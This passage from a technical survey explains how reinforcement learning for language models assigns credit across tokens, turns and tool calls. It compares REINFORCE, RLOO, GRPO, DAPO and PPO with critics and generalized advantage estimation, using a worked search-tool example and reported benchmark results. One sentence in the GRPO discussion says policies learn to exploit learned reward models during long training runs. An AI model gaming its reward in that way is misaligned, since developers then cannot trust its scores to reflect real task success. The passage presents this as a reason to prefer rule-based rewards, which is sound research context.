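# Credit assignment across tokens, turns and tool calls in language model reinforcement learning

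## The problem: one reward for many tokens, turns and tool calls

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of many earlier decisions led to a later result. Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, raised it for programs that play chess or checkers, where the game ends in a win or a loss after the program has made a vast number of internal decisions. The same problem arises in reinforcement learning for language models, where the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

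The *policy* is the model under training, treated as a probability distribution over the next token (a word or a piece of one) given everything in its context. An *episode* is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final reward. If the model can use tools, an episode consists of *turns*. In each turn, the model writes a response that ends in either a tool call or the final answer. After a tool call, the tool's output joins the context and the next turn begins. The *prefix* is everything in the context up to a given token or turn.

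In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained models in this way to answer factual questions with a search engine. The model reasons, writes a query, gets three passages back, and can search again until its budget runs out. When it gives its final answer, a program checks whether that answer exactly matches the reference. The reward depends only on this check, and the queries are not scored separately. Such an *outcome reward* is attractive because it requires only a question, a reference answer and a reliable way to compare the two, as Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*. Nobody has to write out an expert's attempt for the model to copy.

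A single reward has to cover everything the model does in an episode, and episodes can be long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, gives rough lengths. A school mathematics problem takes 200 to 800 tokens and a competition problem takes 10,000 to 30,000 or more, both in a single turn. Fixing a bug in a real software repository, the task in the SWE-bench benchmark, takes 20 to over 100 turns and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more. These ranges pool quite different set-ups, so they are useful only as orders of magnitude. One configuration cited in the survey averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per episode. Its pass-or-fail reward carried at most one bit of information, which the algorithm had to spread over all of those turns.

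### Tokens or turns as actions

Reinforcement learning theory describes behavior as a sequence of states and actions, and a language model fits this description in two ways. In the token-level version, which *From r to Q* (2024) formalizes, the action is the next token and the state is all the tokens before it, so a 20,000-token solution is a sequence of 20,000 actions. The next state is the current state with the chosen token appended, so the transition is deterministic.

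In the turn-level version, *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines the state as the full history up to and including the latest tool output or user message, and the action as the model's entire response. The next state then depends on the environment as well as the model, because a web page may have changed, a command may time out, or the history may leave out facts about the environment that affect the result. Under this definition, a task with only one turn is one choice followed by one reward, which *SeeUPO* (2026) identifies as a contextual bandit.

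Turn-level and token-level descriptions can represent the same behavior. *ArCHer* (2024), an early method for training agents over many turns, gives a way to build a token-level process from a turn-level one so that a given policy has the same expected reward in both. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of their log probabilities. In the basic update, giving a turn one unit of credit is therefore the same as giving each of its tokens one unit. The code in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a broad overview of the field, implements this by copying each turn's credit onto every token in the turn.

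An algorithm that assigns credit to each token could, in principle, separate the word that spoiled a search query from the harmless words around it, but it has to make many thousands of estimates. Assigning credit to whole turns reduces that number to 64 but loses the distinction between words. Tool use also makes the token-level chain uneven, because most steps add one token while the step at the end of a turn adds a whole block of tool output. Li, Zhou and colleagues argue that this unevenness makes it harder to train a critic, a model that predicts the reward from a prefix.

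### The policy gradient

The algorithms in this area nearly all rest on one rule, the policy gradient. Sample some episodes from the policy. For each action in them, find the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make that action more likely from the same prefix. Multiply that direction by a number, positive to encourage the action and negative to discourage it. Add up the results and move the parameters a small step that way. In symbols:

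∇J = E[ Σₜ cₜ · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here J is the expected reward, π(aₜ | sₜ) is the policy's probability of action aₜ given prefix sₜ, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, E is an average over sampled episodes, and cₜ is the *credit*. Practical algorithms such as PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) also limit how far one update can move the probabilities, but credit appears in the same place in their updates.

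In the simplest version, known as REINFORCE, cₜ is the final reward R for every action in the episode. Zhang rightly rates this as the crudest credit assignment of all the common algorithms, but it is correct on average. An action that makes success more likely will appear more often in successful episodes than in failed ones, so over enough episodes the net update favors it. In any one batch, though, a useless action in a successful episode gets the same credit as the action that made the episode succeed.

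### Why tool outputs stay out of the update

The sum in the formula runs over the model's own actions, but an episode with tools also contains a lot of text that the model didn't write. The standard practice is to *mask* this text so that it contributes nothing to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. *Selective Rollout* (2026), a paper on training agents, describes the procedure. The trainer feeds the whole episode through the model in a single pass to get the probability of the token at each position. It then keeps only the log-probabilities of tokens the model wrote and multiplies them by the credit.

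Masking tool output follows from the mathematics. The probability of an episode is the product of the model's probabilities for its own tokens and the environment's probabilities for what the tools return, so its logarithm is a sum. The environment's terms do not contain the model's parameters, so their gradient is zero. Code without a mask replaces that zero with the gradient of the log-probability the model assigns to the tool output. The update then trains the model to predict that output better when the credit is positive and worse when it is negative. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, raises the concern that without the mask, the reward would encourage the model to memorize the rows the database returned.

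The model isn't trained on the tokens of masked text, such as a fetched page, but the text stays in the context, where the model can use it in later turns. A query that fetched a useful page can therefore still earn credit, because the page raises the chance of a right answer and so the expected reward.

Jin and colleagues tested the effect of omitting the mask by training the same seven-billion-parameter model with PPO twice, once with the mask and once without. Averaged over seven question-answering datasets, the masked run gave an exactly matching answer 43.1% of the time and the unmasked run 34.3%, and the unmasked run was behind on every dataset. The size of the gap may not carry over to other models and algorithms. The unmasked run still beat the paper's baseline of ordinary retrieval without any such training, which scored 30.4%, so someone who forgot the mask and looked only at the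 final score could easily have taken the run for a modest success. *Selective Rollout* mentions a more visible symptom, large spikes in the size of the gradient when a tool returns unexpected text. Masking bugs also occur in supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example transcripts. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed training runs, has a chapter on one that "silently kills" this stage.

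### Baseline, value and advantage

Some of the noise in REINFORCE comes from the arbitrary choice of which reward counts as zero. Suppose a grader gave 101 for a right answer and 100 for a wrong one. The best policy would be the same as with 1 and 0, but every sampled action would be pushed strongly toward higher probability, and learning would depend on the small differences between these pushes. Subtracting a reference reward, the *baseline* b, fixes this by making the credit R − b.

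Subtracting b does not change the average update, provided that b does not depend on the action taken. The probabilities of all possible actions from a prefix add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so their gradients add up to 0, and multiplying by b leaves 0. The subtraction does change how much the update varies from batch to batch. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm, uses the average reward of several episodes on the same prompt as its baseline.

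A baseline can also differ from prefix to prefix, and the natural candidate is the *value* of the prefix, V(s): the expected final reward if the current policy carries on from there. Write Q(s, a) for the expected final reward if the policy takes action a at that point and then carries on as usual. The *advantage* of the action is the difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage measures how much better the action is than what the policy does on average from the same prefix. Using it in place of cₜ leaves REINFORCE's expected update unchanged, but the action no longer gets credit for the effect of earlier actions or for luck in what came afterwards. If the advantages were known, there would be little reason to use any other credit. In a real run they are unknown, and methods differ in how they estimate them and in what the estimate requires.

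### A running example

Suppose a policy has to look up the year a certain bridge opened, using a search tool. It makes four attempts, and each receives a reward of 1 for the right year and 0 otherwise.

- Episode A: a good search finds the right page, a second search in different words returns the same page, and the model answers correctly. Reward 1.
- Episode B: a good search, then the right answer. Reward 1.
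- Episode C: a good search, but the model misreads the page, takes the year construction began for the year of opening, and answers wrongly. Reward 0.
- Episode D: a bad search brings up a different bridge, and the model answers wrongly. Reward 0.

We can determine exactly which of these actions deserve reinforcement if we know the values. Suppose the value is 1/2 at the start, 2/3 after a good search, still 2/3 after the redundant one, and 0 after a bad search. These values are consistent if the policy searches well three times in four, since 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. Suppose also that the tool always returns the same page for the same query. Then the advantage of an action is the value after it minus the value before it, with the final reward used as the value at the end.

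| Episode | Action | Value before | Value after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good search | 1/2 | 2/3 | +1/6 |
| A | Redundant search | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| A | Right answer | 2/3 | 1 | +1/3 |
| B | Good search | 1/2 | 2/3 | +1/6 |
| B | Right answer | 2/3 | 1 | +1/3 |
| C | Good search | 1/2 | 2/3 | +1/6 |
| C | Misreading and wrong answer | 2/3 | 0 | −2/3 |
| D | Bad search | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |
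| D | Wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The advantages in each episode add up to its reward minus the starting value of 1/2, because each action starts from the value where the previous one ended.

The good search in episode C gets the same positive credit as the one in B, even though C failed, because both were the same action from the same prefix. The wrong answer in D gets no blame because, after the bad search, every continuation of this policy ends in failure. The redundant search also gets zero credit, because the reward does not penalize searches and the second one did not lower the chance of success. A developer who wants shorter episodes has to put that preference into the reward, since no credit-assignment method will add it.

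Advantages also depend on the current policy, so the same words in the same context can deserve different credit a few hundred updates later. If the model learns to read the page without error, the value after a good search rises to 1 and the value at the start rises to 3/4. The advantage of a good search then rises from +1/6 to +1/4, while the advantage of a right answer after it falls from +1/3 to 0, because the policy now always answers correctly from there.

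The example stipulates the values in the two value columns. A training algorithm has only the four transcripts and their rewards (1, 1, 0 and 0), and it has to use them to produce a number for each of the nine actions.

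## Giving every token the same credit

The simplest way to fill in those nine numbers is to compute one number per episode from its final reward and copy it onto every token the model wrote. This is *outcome-only credit*. REINFORCE, RLOO and GRPO all work this way and differ only in how they turn rewards into that number.

### From rewards to credit

REINFORCE uses the reward itself as the credit, so every action in episodes A and B gets 1 and every action in C and D gets 0. The failed episodes therefore don't affect the update.

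RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples k episodes for the same prompt and subtracts from each reward the average of the others. *Aligning to What?* (2025) gives the formula:

cᵢ = Rᵢ − (1/(k−1)) · Σⱼ≠ᵢ Rⱼ

For episode A, the other three rewards are 1, 0 and 0, which average 1/3, so the credit is +2/3. For episode C, the others average 2/3, so the credit is −2/3. Each episode's baseline excludes its own reward, so the baseline cannot depend on the episode's actions, and the estimate is unbiased. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out that RLOO also needs no critic, which saves memory compared with PPO. *Back to Basics* (2024) applied RLOO to language models, treating the whole response as one action, which doesn't change the basic update.

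GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which also used the group's scores to avoid training a critic. It subtracts the average of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

cᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

In the running example, the mean and standard deviation are both 1/2, so the credits are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Unlike in RLOO, the baseline includes the episode's own reward. This is harmless because Rᵢ − mean(R) is always (k−1)/k times the RLOO credit, so every credit shrinks by the same factor. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per prompt than other methods, because a response's credit comes entirely from comparison with the other responses to that prompt.

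| Episode | Action | True advantage | REINFORCE | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good search | +1/6 | 1 | +2/3 | +1 |
| A | Redundant search | 0 | 1 | +2/3 | +1 |
| A | Right answer | +1/3 | 1 | +2/3 | +1 |
| B | Good search | +1/6 | 1 | +2/3 | +1 |
| B | Right answer | +1/3 | 1 | +2/3 | +1 |
| C | Good search | +1/6 | 0 | −2/3 | −1 |
| C | Misreading and wrong answer | −2/3 | 0 | −2/3 | −1 |
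| D | Bad search | −1/2 | 0 | −2/3 | −1 |
| D | Wrong answer | 0 | 0 | −2/3 | −1 |

RLOO and GRPO penalize the good search in C as much as the misreading that followed it, and reward the redundant search in A as much as the right answer.

### Why the errors average out

Outcome-only credit still works because the sampler draws each action at random, using only the policy's probabilities given the prefix. Episodes that reach the same prefix s but take different actions therefore differ systematically only in that action and its consequences, just as the arms of a randomized trial differ only in the treatment. The average reward of the episodes that take action a after s is Q(s, a).

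Take a baseline b that does not depend on the action, and average the update at prefix s over everything the policy might do there and afterwards:

E[ (R − b) · ∇ log π(a | s) ] = Σₐ π(a | s) · (Q(s, a) − b) · ∇ log π(a | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · A(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s)

The choice of baseline does not affect the average update, so the last step replaces b with V(s). This gives the update with the true advantages.

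In the running example, the baseline is the starting value, 1/2. A good search leads to a right answer two times in three, so its credit is +1/2 two times in three and −1/2 otherwise, which averages +1/6. A bad search always gets −1/2. These averages equal the true advantages. After a good search, the average credit is +1/2 for a right answer, −1/2 for a misreading and +1/6 for a redundant search. Each is 1/6 above the true advantage, and because the excess is the same for all three, it cancels. The redundant search's positive average credit therefore does not make it more likely on average.

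Giving every token the same credit makes the update noisy. The credit for a good search has a mean of 1/6 and a standard deviation of 0.47, so it takes 32 such searches to bring the standard error of the average down to half the mean. An action that changes the chance of success by one percentage point needs about 10,000 samples for the same relative precision. In a long episode, most tokens change the chance of success by less than that, but each one still adds noise to the update.

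### What the argument takes for granted

The derivation applies to an exact average at one prefix under the current policy, but real training has few samples. Sixteen long responses to one prompt usually diverge early. After that, each prefix occurs only once, so the samples don't include the alternatives at that prefix. The cancellation has to happen across different but similar prefixes, through the parameters they share.

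Because the model uses the same parameters in every context, credit errors in one context can also affect its behavior in others. If a batch happens to reward redundant searches, the model may search twice on other questions too, until later batches correct it. Even exact advantages would not prevent all such spillover. An update that makes a useful action more likely can also raise the probability of an action with zero advantage if both probabilities depend on the same parameters. A token can therefore become more common during training without ever having contributed to the reward.

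The policy also changes while it trains on a set of sampled responses. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, describes sampling 8,192 responses at a time and splitting them into 16 batches, with one update for each. From the second batch on, the policy being updated is no longer the one that produced the responses. The usual correction multiplies each token's credit by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that sampled it. This accounts for the change in that token's probability, but the tokens before and after it still come from the old policy.

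PPO and GRPO then *clip* this ratio to keep the policy from moving too far. A token with positive credit stops contributing to the update once its ratio exceeds 1 + ε, and a token with negative credit stops once its ratio falls below 1 − ε. Implementations apply this test to each token separately, as *VeriGate* (2026) notes, so two tokens with the same credit in the same response can get quite different updates. The averaging argument does not account for dropping some tokens' updates based on how far their probabilities have already moved.

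Clipping affects rare tokens most. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, illustrates this with the usual setting of ε = 0.2. A token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the clip takes effect, while the limit for a token at 0.9 is 1.08, which a probability can never reach. The tokens that hit the upper limit in DAPO's runs had an average probability below 0.2. DAPO raises the upper limit on the ratio of new to old probability from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. In the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, DeepSeek used ε = 10. DeepSeek warns that a low value cuts off the gradient for many tokens and harms performance, while a high one can make training unstable.

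### Dividing by the length of the response

As originally defined, GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses, which divides each token's credit by the response's length. A failed response with advantage −1 gives each of its tokens −0.001 if it is 1,000 tokens long and −0.0001 if it is 10,000 tokens long.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identified a bias caused by dividing each response's loss by its length. Short correct responses get a stronger push per token than long ones, while long wrong responses get a weaker penalty per token than short ones, so the policy drifts toward long wrong answers.

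If we ignore the standard deviation and hold the baseline b fixed, giving every token credit (R − b)/L, where L is the length of the answer, is the same as running REINFORCE with (R − b)/L as the reward. For a wrong answer, where R = 0, this reward is −b/L, which rises toward zero as the answer gets longer. The baseline no longer cancels because it is divided by L, which depends on what the model writes.

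Liu and colleagues proposed a correction, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), which removes the standard deviation and replaces the response's length with a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the open Qwen2.5 family on competition mathematics with each algorithm. Responses grew longer in both runs as the reward rose, but only GRPO's kept growing after the reward's rise had slowed. On five test sets, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter than GRPO's. Liu and colleagues claim only that Dr. GRPO maintained reasoning performance while using fewer tokens.

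DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone, wrote longer responses as training went on, and many people took this as a sign that its reasoning was developing. Liu and colleagues argue that the length bias may account for part of the growth. That is plausible, but the objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by length, so it is unclear how much the bias affected that run. The bias also occurs outside GRPO. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO, and all five divided by response length, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect that the division came from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

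Length bias could also distort experiments that aren't about length. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that under GRPO, training only on successful responses makes the model's responses shorter, while training only on failed ones makes them longer. The paper used the unbiased version of GRPO to repeat its comparison of the two kinds of training data and got the same trends.

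*DAPO* divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so each token in a group carries equal weight. It gives a reason similar to Liu and colleagues', that dividing by each response's own length penalizes long, repetitive gibberish too little and gives too little weight to the reasoning in long, good responses. Unlike Dr. GRPO's constant, the total varies from group to group. *λ-GRPO* (2025) calls all of these weightings heuristic and proposes learning the weights during training. Training agents involves the same choice about how to weight long and short turns.

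### Dividing by the standard deviation

With pass-or-fail rewards and a success rate of p, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(p(1 − p)), which is small when a question is very hard or very easy. GRPO divides by this standard deviation, which increases the weight of such questions. If one response in 16 is right, GRPO gives it +3.87 and the other fifteen −0.26 each. If half are right, each right response gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1.

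In the limit of large groups, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards changes what the update maximizes on each question from the success rate p to 2·arcsin(√p). This function always rises with p, so the division does not reverse the direction of the update on any single question, but it does change the trade-offs between questions. A gain of one percentage point counts about 3.6 times as much at a success rate of 2% as at 50%.

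Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias. Whether it is harmful depends on the developer's goal. A developer might want extra weight on hard questions, but probably not on questions the model already answers correctly almost every time. Their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of this bias, because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once. DAPO keeps the division that causes the bias and still gets good results.

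### Groups with equal rewards

If all responses to a prompt get the same reward, each reward equals the group mean and every credit is 0. (Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero.) Such a group contributes nothing to training, although it takes as much compute to generate as any other.

If each of k responses to a task succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that they all succeed or all fail is pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ. When that happens, every response gets the same reward, so a method that compares each reward with the group average learns nothing from that group. With 16 responses, the chance is negligible at p = 1/2, but 19% at p = 0.9 and 85% at p = 0.01. Training therefore stalls on tasks the model almost never solves and slows down on tasks it has nearly mastered.

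DAPO's remedy is *dynamic sampling*, in which the trainer discards groups whose responses are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) notes that the extra responses require more computation, but DAPO's run reached the same performance sooner with dynamic sampling than without it. The method cannot help with a question the model never answers correctly.

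DAPO also deals with responses that hit the length limit. Counting them as failures puts negative credit on every token of what may have been sound reasoning. DAPO first left these responses out of the update and then added a penalty that grows gradually over the last 4,096 of the 20,480 tokens allowed. The paper reports the effect of adding each change to the ones before it, for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students:

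| Training method | AIME 2024 score (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + leaving out truncated responses | 36 |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + gradual length penalty | 41 |
| + equal weight per token | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 |

The measured gain from each change depends on the order in which DAPO added the changes, and AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the one-point gain from weighting tokens equally is weak evidence. DAPO describes the main benefit of that change as steadier training. Even so, the changes together raised the score from 30 to 50 while every token of a response kept the same advantage. Before comparing a finer credit method with GRPO, it helps to check which version of GRPO is the baseline.

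### The case for keeping it simple

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known success of outcome-only credit. DeepSeek trained it using GRPO with two rule-based rewards, one for a correct answer and one for the required format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 updates, with responses that could run to 65,536 tokens late in training. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning, including models that score individual steps, because it had found that policies learn to exploit them in long training runs and because retraining them takes a lot of compute. The report shows that uniform credit was good enough for this task, but it doesn't compare it with a finer-grained method using the same compute.

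*Back to Basics* also found that a simpler method worked better when training on human preferences. Plain REINFORCE beat PPO, which uses a learned critic, in every combination of dataset and model tested, with win rates 3.2% to 20.3% higher.

Theory offers some support. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, ask how much a learner loses if it sees only an episode's total reward and not the reward of each step. They start from a fixed set of n episodes. They fit a function that scores individual steps so that the scores in each episode add up to its total as closely as possible, and then train on those scores as if they were real step rewards. The resulting error in a policy's expected reward is at most of the order of

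H^(3/2) · √( C · log(|ℛ|/δ) / n )

Here H is the number of steps, |ℛ| is the number of candidate scoring functions, and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. The coverage measure C is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes a given step and how often the data-collecting policy took it. The bound grows polynomially with H, not exponentially. Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome rewards are statistically no harder to learn from than step rewards, up to polynomial factors, and that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms. The polynomial factors can be large. For example, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many episodes to keep the bound constant.

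The most important term is C, which counts visits to a step by any route and so can be exponentially smaller than the same ratio for whole episodes. In a language model, however, the prefix contains the full history, so only one route leads to each final step and the two ratios are equal. The theorem still gives similar guarantees for outcome and step rewards, but for long texts both may be too loose to be useful.

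The equivalence also has exceptions. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study a learner that collects its own data. They prove a similar polynomial bound, but they also construct a two-step task where a learner that sees only the final reward needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with d, the dimension of the reward function. With a reward at each step, about d²/ε² episodes are enough to come within ε of the best policy. Unlike GRPO, the algorithms in both papers fit explicit functions to the rewards. Their results therefore concern how much information the reward data contain, and an algorithm that assigns the same number to every token may use that information less well.

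### The case against

A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information, when success and failure are equally likely. It carries 0.47 bits at a success rate of 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. John Schulman and Thinking Machines pointed out in 2025 that the information from a policy-gradient episode does not grow with its length, whereas a model that learns by imitation gets information from every token. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used 512 responses in each of 10,400 updates, so it had about 5.3 million correctness rewards, which together carry at most two-thirds of a megabyte of information.

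A little information can therefore produce a large improvement if the model already has most of the skill. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B before any reinforcement learning. It averaged 0.0% on five mathematics test sets with the prompt format DeepSeek had used, and 38.2% with no format. A run that starts with DeepSeek's format could show a large gain largely by restoring abilities the model already had. Tasks that require new abilities are likely to need more information. Any method that uses only the same episodes and final rewards has the same limit on information. A critic can reduce noise by combining evidence from many episodes, but more information has to come from extra sampling or from rewards on intermediate steps.

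AI researcher Andrej Karpathy objected in 2025 that outcome-only training reinforces every mistake in an episode that reaches the right answer. *ProAS* (Ding, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such mistakes are in agents trained with GRPO. It built a graph of valid steps from successful episodes and counted any action that did not match the graph as unreasonable. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, unreasonable actions made up 41.6% of the actions in successful episodes in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and 39.6% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. These figures are probably somewhat high, since the graph may lack some valid steps.

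They also tested whether these actions do harm. From one fixed state in ALFWorld, the model succeeded in 82% of 50 continuations with a clean history and in 58% with four unreasonable steps inserted into the history. In a second test, they took a failed episode, blocked the original action at one of four points, and sampled again. When they blocked the action followed by the most wasted steps, 47 by their count, 24% of the continuations succeeded. None succeeded when they blocked the action followed by only 4. GRPO would have given all four actions the same blame. Each test used a single episode, so the percentages illustrate the effect but don't show how large it usually is.

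This is all consistent with the averaging argument. If unreasonable steps lower the chance of success, GRPO will discourage them given enough episodes, but Ding and colleagues' runs lasted 150 updates. Zhang likewise argues that uniform credit works for shorter episodes but becomes less informative over dozens of turns.

Finer credit did better than GRPO in direct comparisons. In *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) shifted credit toward the tokens that most influenced the final answer and report significant gains on mathematics. Ding and colleagues removed positive credit from unreasonable actions and, in failed episodes, moved blame toward actions followed by more wasted steps, which raised GRPO's success rate on ALFWorld by 16.7 points for the small model. But their method starts with a collection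 of successful episodes that plain GRPO does not have, so part of the gain may come from this extra information rather than better use of the final reward.

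## Training a critic to assign credit

PPO trains a critic alongside the policy. The critic learns from the same kind of episodes and final rewards that GRPO uses, but its predictions let the trainer compute separate credit for each token.

### How PPO trains the critic

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, describe the usual set-up. The critic starts as a copy of the initial policy, or of a reward model if there is one, with a new output layer that produces a single number instead of next-token probabilities. One pass over an episode gives a prediction V̂(sₜ) for every prefix. The trainer then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error:

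L = average over t of ½ · (V̂(sₜ) − Gₜ)²

Here Gₜ is the total reward from that prefix onward. When the only reward comes at the end, Gₜ is the same for every prefix in an episode. In the running example, it is 1 throughout episodes A and B and 0 throughout C and D. A prefix's value is the average reward of the episodes that pass through it. The critic can learn this average from individual targets because predicting the average minimizes the squared error. Long prefixes almost never repeat, so the critic can learn their values only by generalizing from similar prefixes.

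### From predictions to credit

The basic quantity is the *temporal-difference error*, or TD error:

δₜ = rₜ + γ · V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

The reward rₜ is 0 at every step except the last, and the value after the last step is 0. The *discount factor* γ reduces the weight of later rewards. The TD error equals the advantage if γ = 1, the critic is exact, and each action fully determines the next prefix.

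*Generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), adds the later TD errors with shrinking weights, much as the older method of eligibility traces does:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλ · δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² · δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, only the action's own TD error counts. At λ = 1 with γ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the sum becomes R − V̂(sₜ), the final reward minus the prediction before the action. With a perfect critic, the running example gives:

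| Episode | Action | Credit at λ = 0 | Credit at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Good search | +1/6 | +1/2 |
| A | Redundant search | 0 | +1/3 |
| A | Right answer | +1/3 | +1/3 |
| C | Good search | +1/6 | −1/2 |
| C | Misreading and wrong answer | −2/3 | −2/3 |
| D | Bad search | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| D | Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |

The credits at λ = 0 are the true advantages. At λ = 1, the good search in C is again blamed for the misreading, as it was under GRPO. *Trust the Critic More* (2026) states that GRPO is the λ = 1 estimator with one baseline for the whole response, and that a critic at λ = 1 only supplies a better baseline. The better baseline does help in episode D, where the wrong answer gets no blame because the critic's prediction had already fallen to 0.

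Suppose the critic rates the prefix after the redundant search at 0.9 instead of the correct 2/3. At λ = 0, the redundant search receives a credit of +0.23 and the right answer only +0.10. The total for the episode is still +0.50, so a check on totals would not reveal the mistake. The redundant search also receives +0.23 in episodes that go on to fail, so more data won't average out the error, and the policy learns to search twice.

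At λ = 1, the same mistake does not bias the policy gradient. The redundant search gets R − 2/3, which averages 0 over successes and failures. The answer that follows gets R − 0.9, which is 0.23 too low whether the answer is right or wrong, so the error cancels on average, as a baseline does. *Le Critique* (2026) states the general rule that an imperfect critic leaves the policy gradient unbiased at λ = 1, though perhaps noisier, while a lower λ introduces bias.

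When λ is between 0 and 1, the bias depends on how long the critic's mistake lasts. If a prediction jumps by 0.23 too much and stays too high for k steps, the step that caused the jump gets too much credit, by 0.23 × (1 − λᵏ) on average. At λ = 0.95, this is 0.01 for a mistake that lasts one step but almost the full 0.23 for one that lasts 100. When each step is a token, a mistake can last many steps, so even a λ close to 1 can pass on most of the critic's error.

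The choice of λ trades noise from later events against bias from the critic. Setting γ below 1, by contrast, changes the goal of training. It discounts a reward more the more tokens come before it, which favors short responses even with a perfect critic. Most work on reasoning models sets γ = 1.

### Why long reasoning broke the standard settings

Before reasoning models, developers commonly ran PPO with λ = 0.95 and a critic copied from a reward model. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) used these settings to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics. The model's responses soon became much shorter, and its accuracy on the AIME competition fell.

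Yuan and colleagues attribute part of the collapse to initializing the critic from a reward model. A reward model is trained to score a response only at its last token, and it tends to give unfinished responses lower scores. When it is used as a critic, its predictions therefore rise along the response. Each rise is a positive TD error, and GAE adds up the errors that follow a token, so early tokens get extra credit regardless of their content.

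They argue that this extra credit led the model to write less, though how it did so is not fully explained. A bonus that depended only on position would be the same for every token the model could have written there, so it would cancel out. The harm must come from how the bonus varies with what the model writes, such as how soon it stops. Still, the responses no longer collapsed once Yuan and colleagues corrected the critic.

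They trace the rest of the problem to λ. The final reward enters GAE through the last TD error, whose weight at λ = 0.95 is about 0.006 for a token 100 steps earlier and 5 × 10⁻²³ for one 1,000 steps earlier. Early tokens therefore get almost all their credit from the critic's predictions. The same decay can affect the critic's training. According to *Hista and Numca* (2026), popular open-source training frameworks compute the critic's target by adding the GAE estimate to the critic's current prediction. Far from the end of a response, this target contains almost no reward, so the critic learns mainly from its own predictions for the next few dozen tokens.

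Yuan and colleagues' VC-PPO (Value-Calibrated PPO) makes two changes to PPO. Before reinforcement learning begins, it samples responses from a fixed policy and trains the critic on their actual final rewards, a step called *value pretraining*. During reinforcement learning, it computes the critic's targets with λ = 1.0, so that the reward reaches every prefix at full strength, and the policy's advantages with a lower λ, to limit noise.

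With a context limit of about 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO scored 5.6% on AIME, GRPO 35.8% and VC-PPO 41.9%. With twice the context, VC-PPO scored 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. Scores also depended on how long the critic was pretrained. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the score was 20.6% with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the longest pretraining overfitted the critic.

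They also varied the policy's λ while keeping the critic's at 1.0:

| λ for the policy | AIME score (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3 |
| 0.95 | 41.3 |
| 0.99 | 41.9 |
| 1.0 | 29.4 |

The drop at 1.0 suggests that this critic's predictions were good enough to justify some bias. The paper also claims that any value function can be used here without biasing the policy gradient, but its derivation shows this only for the prediction that serves as the baseline. When λ is below 1, predictions for later prefixes remain in the formula and can bias the update, as the 0.9 did in the running example.

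Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, combined these changes with several from DAPO and made λ depend on the length l of the response:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 · l)

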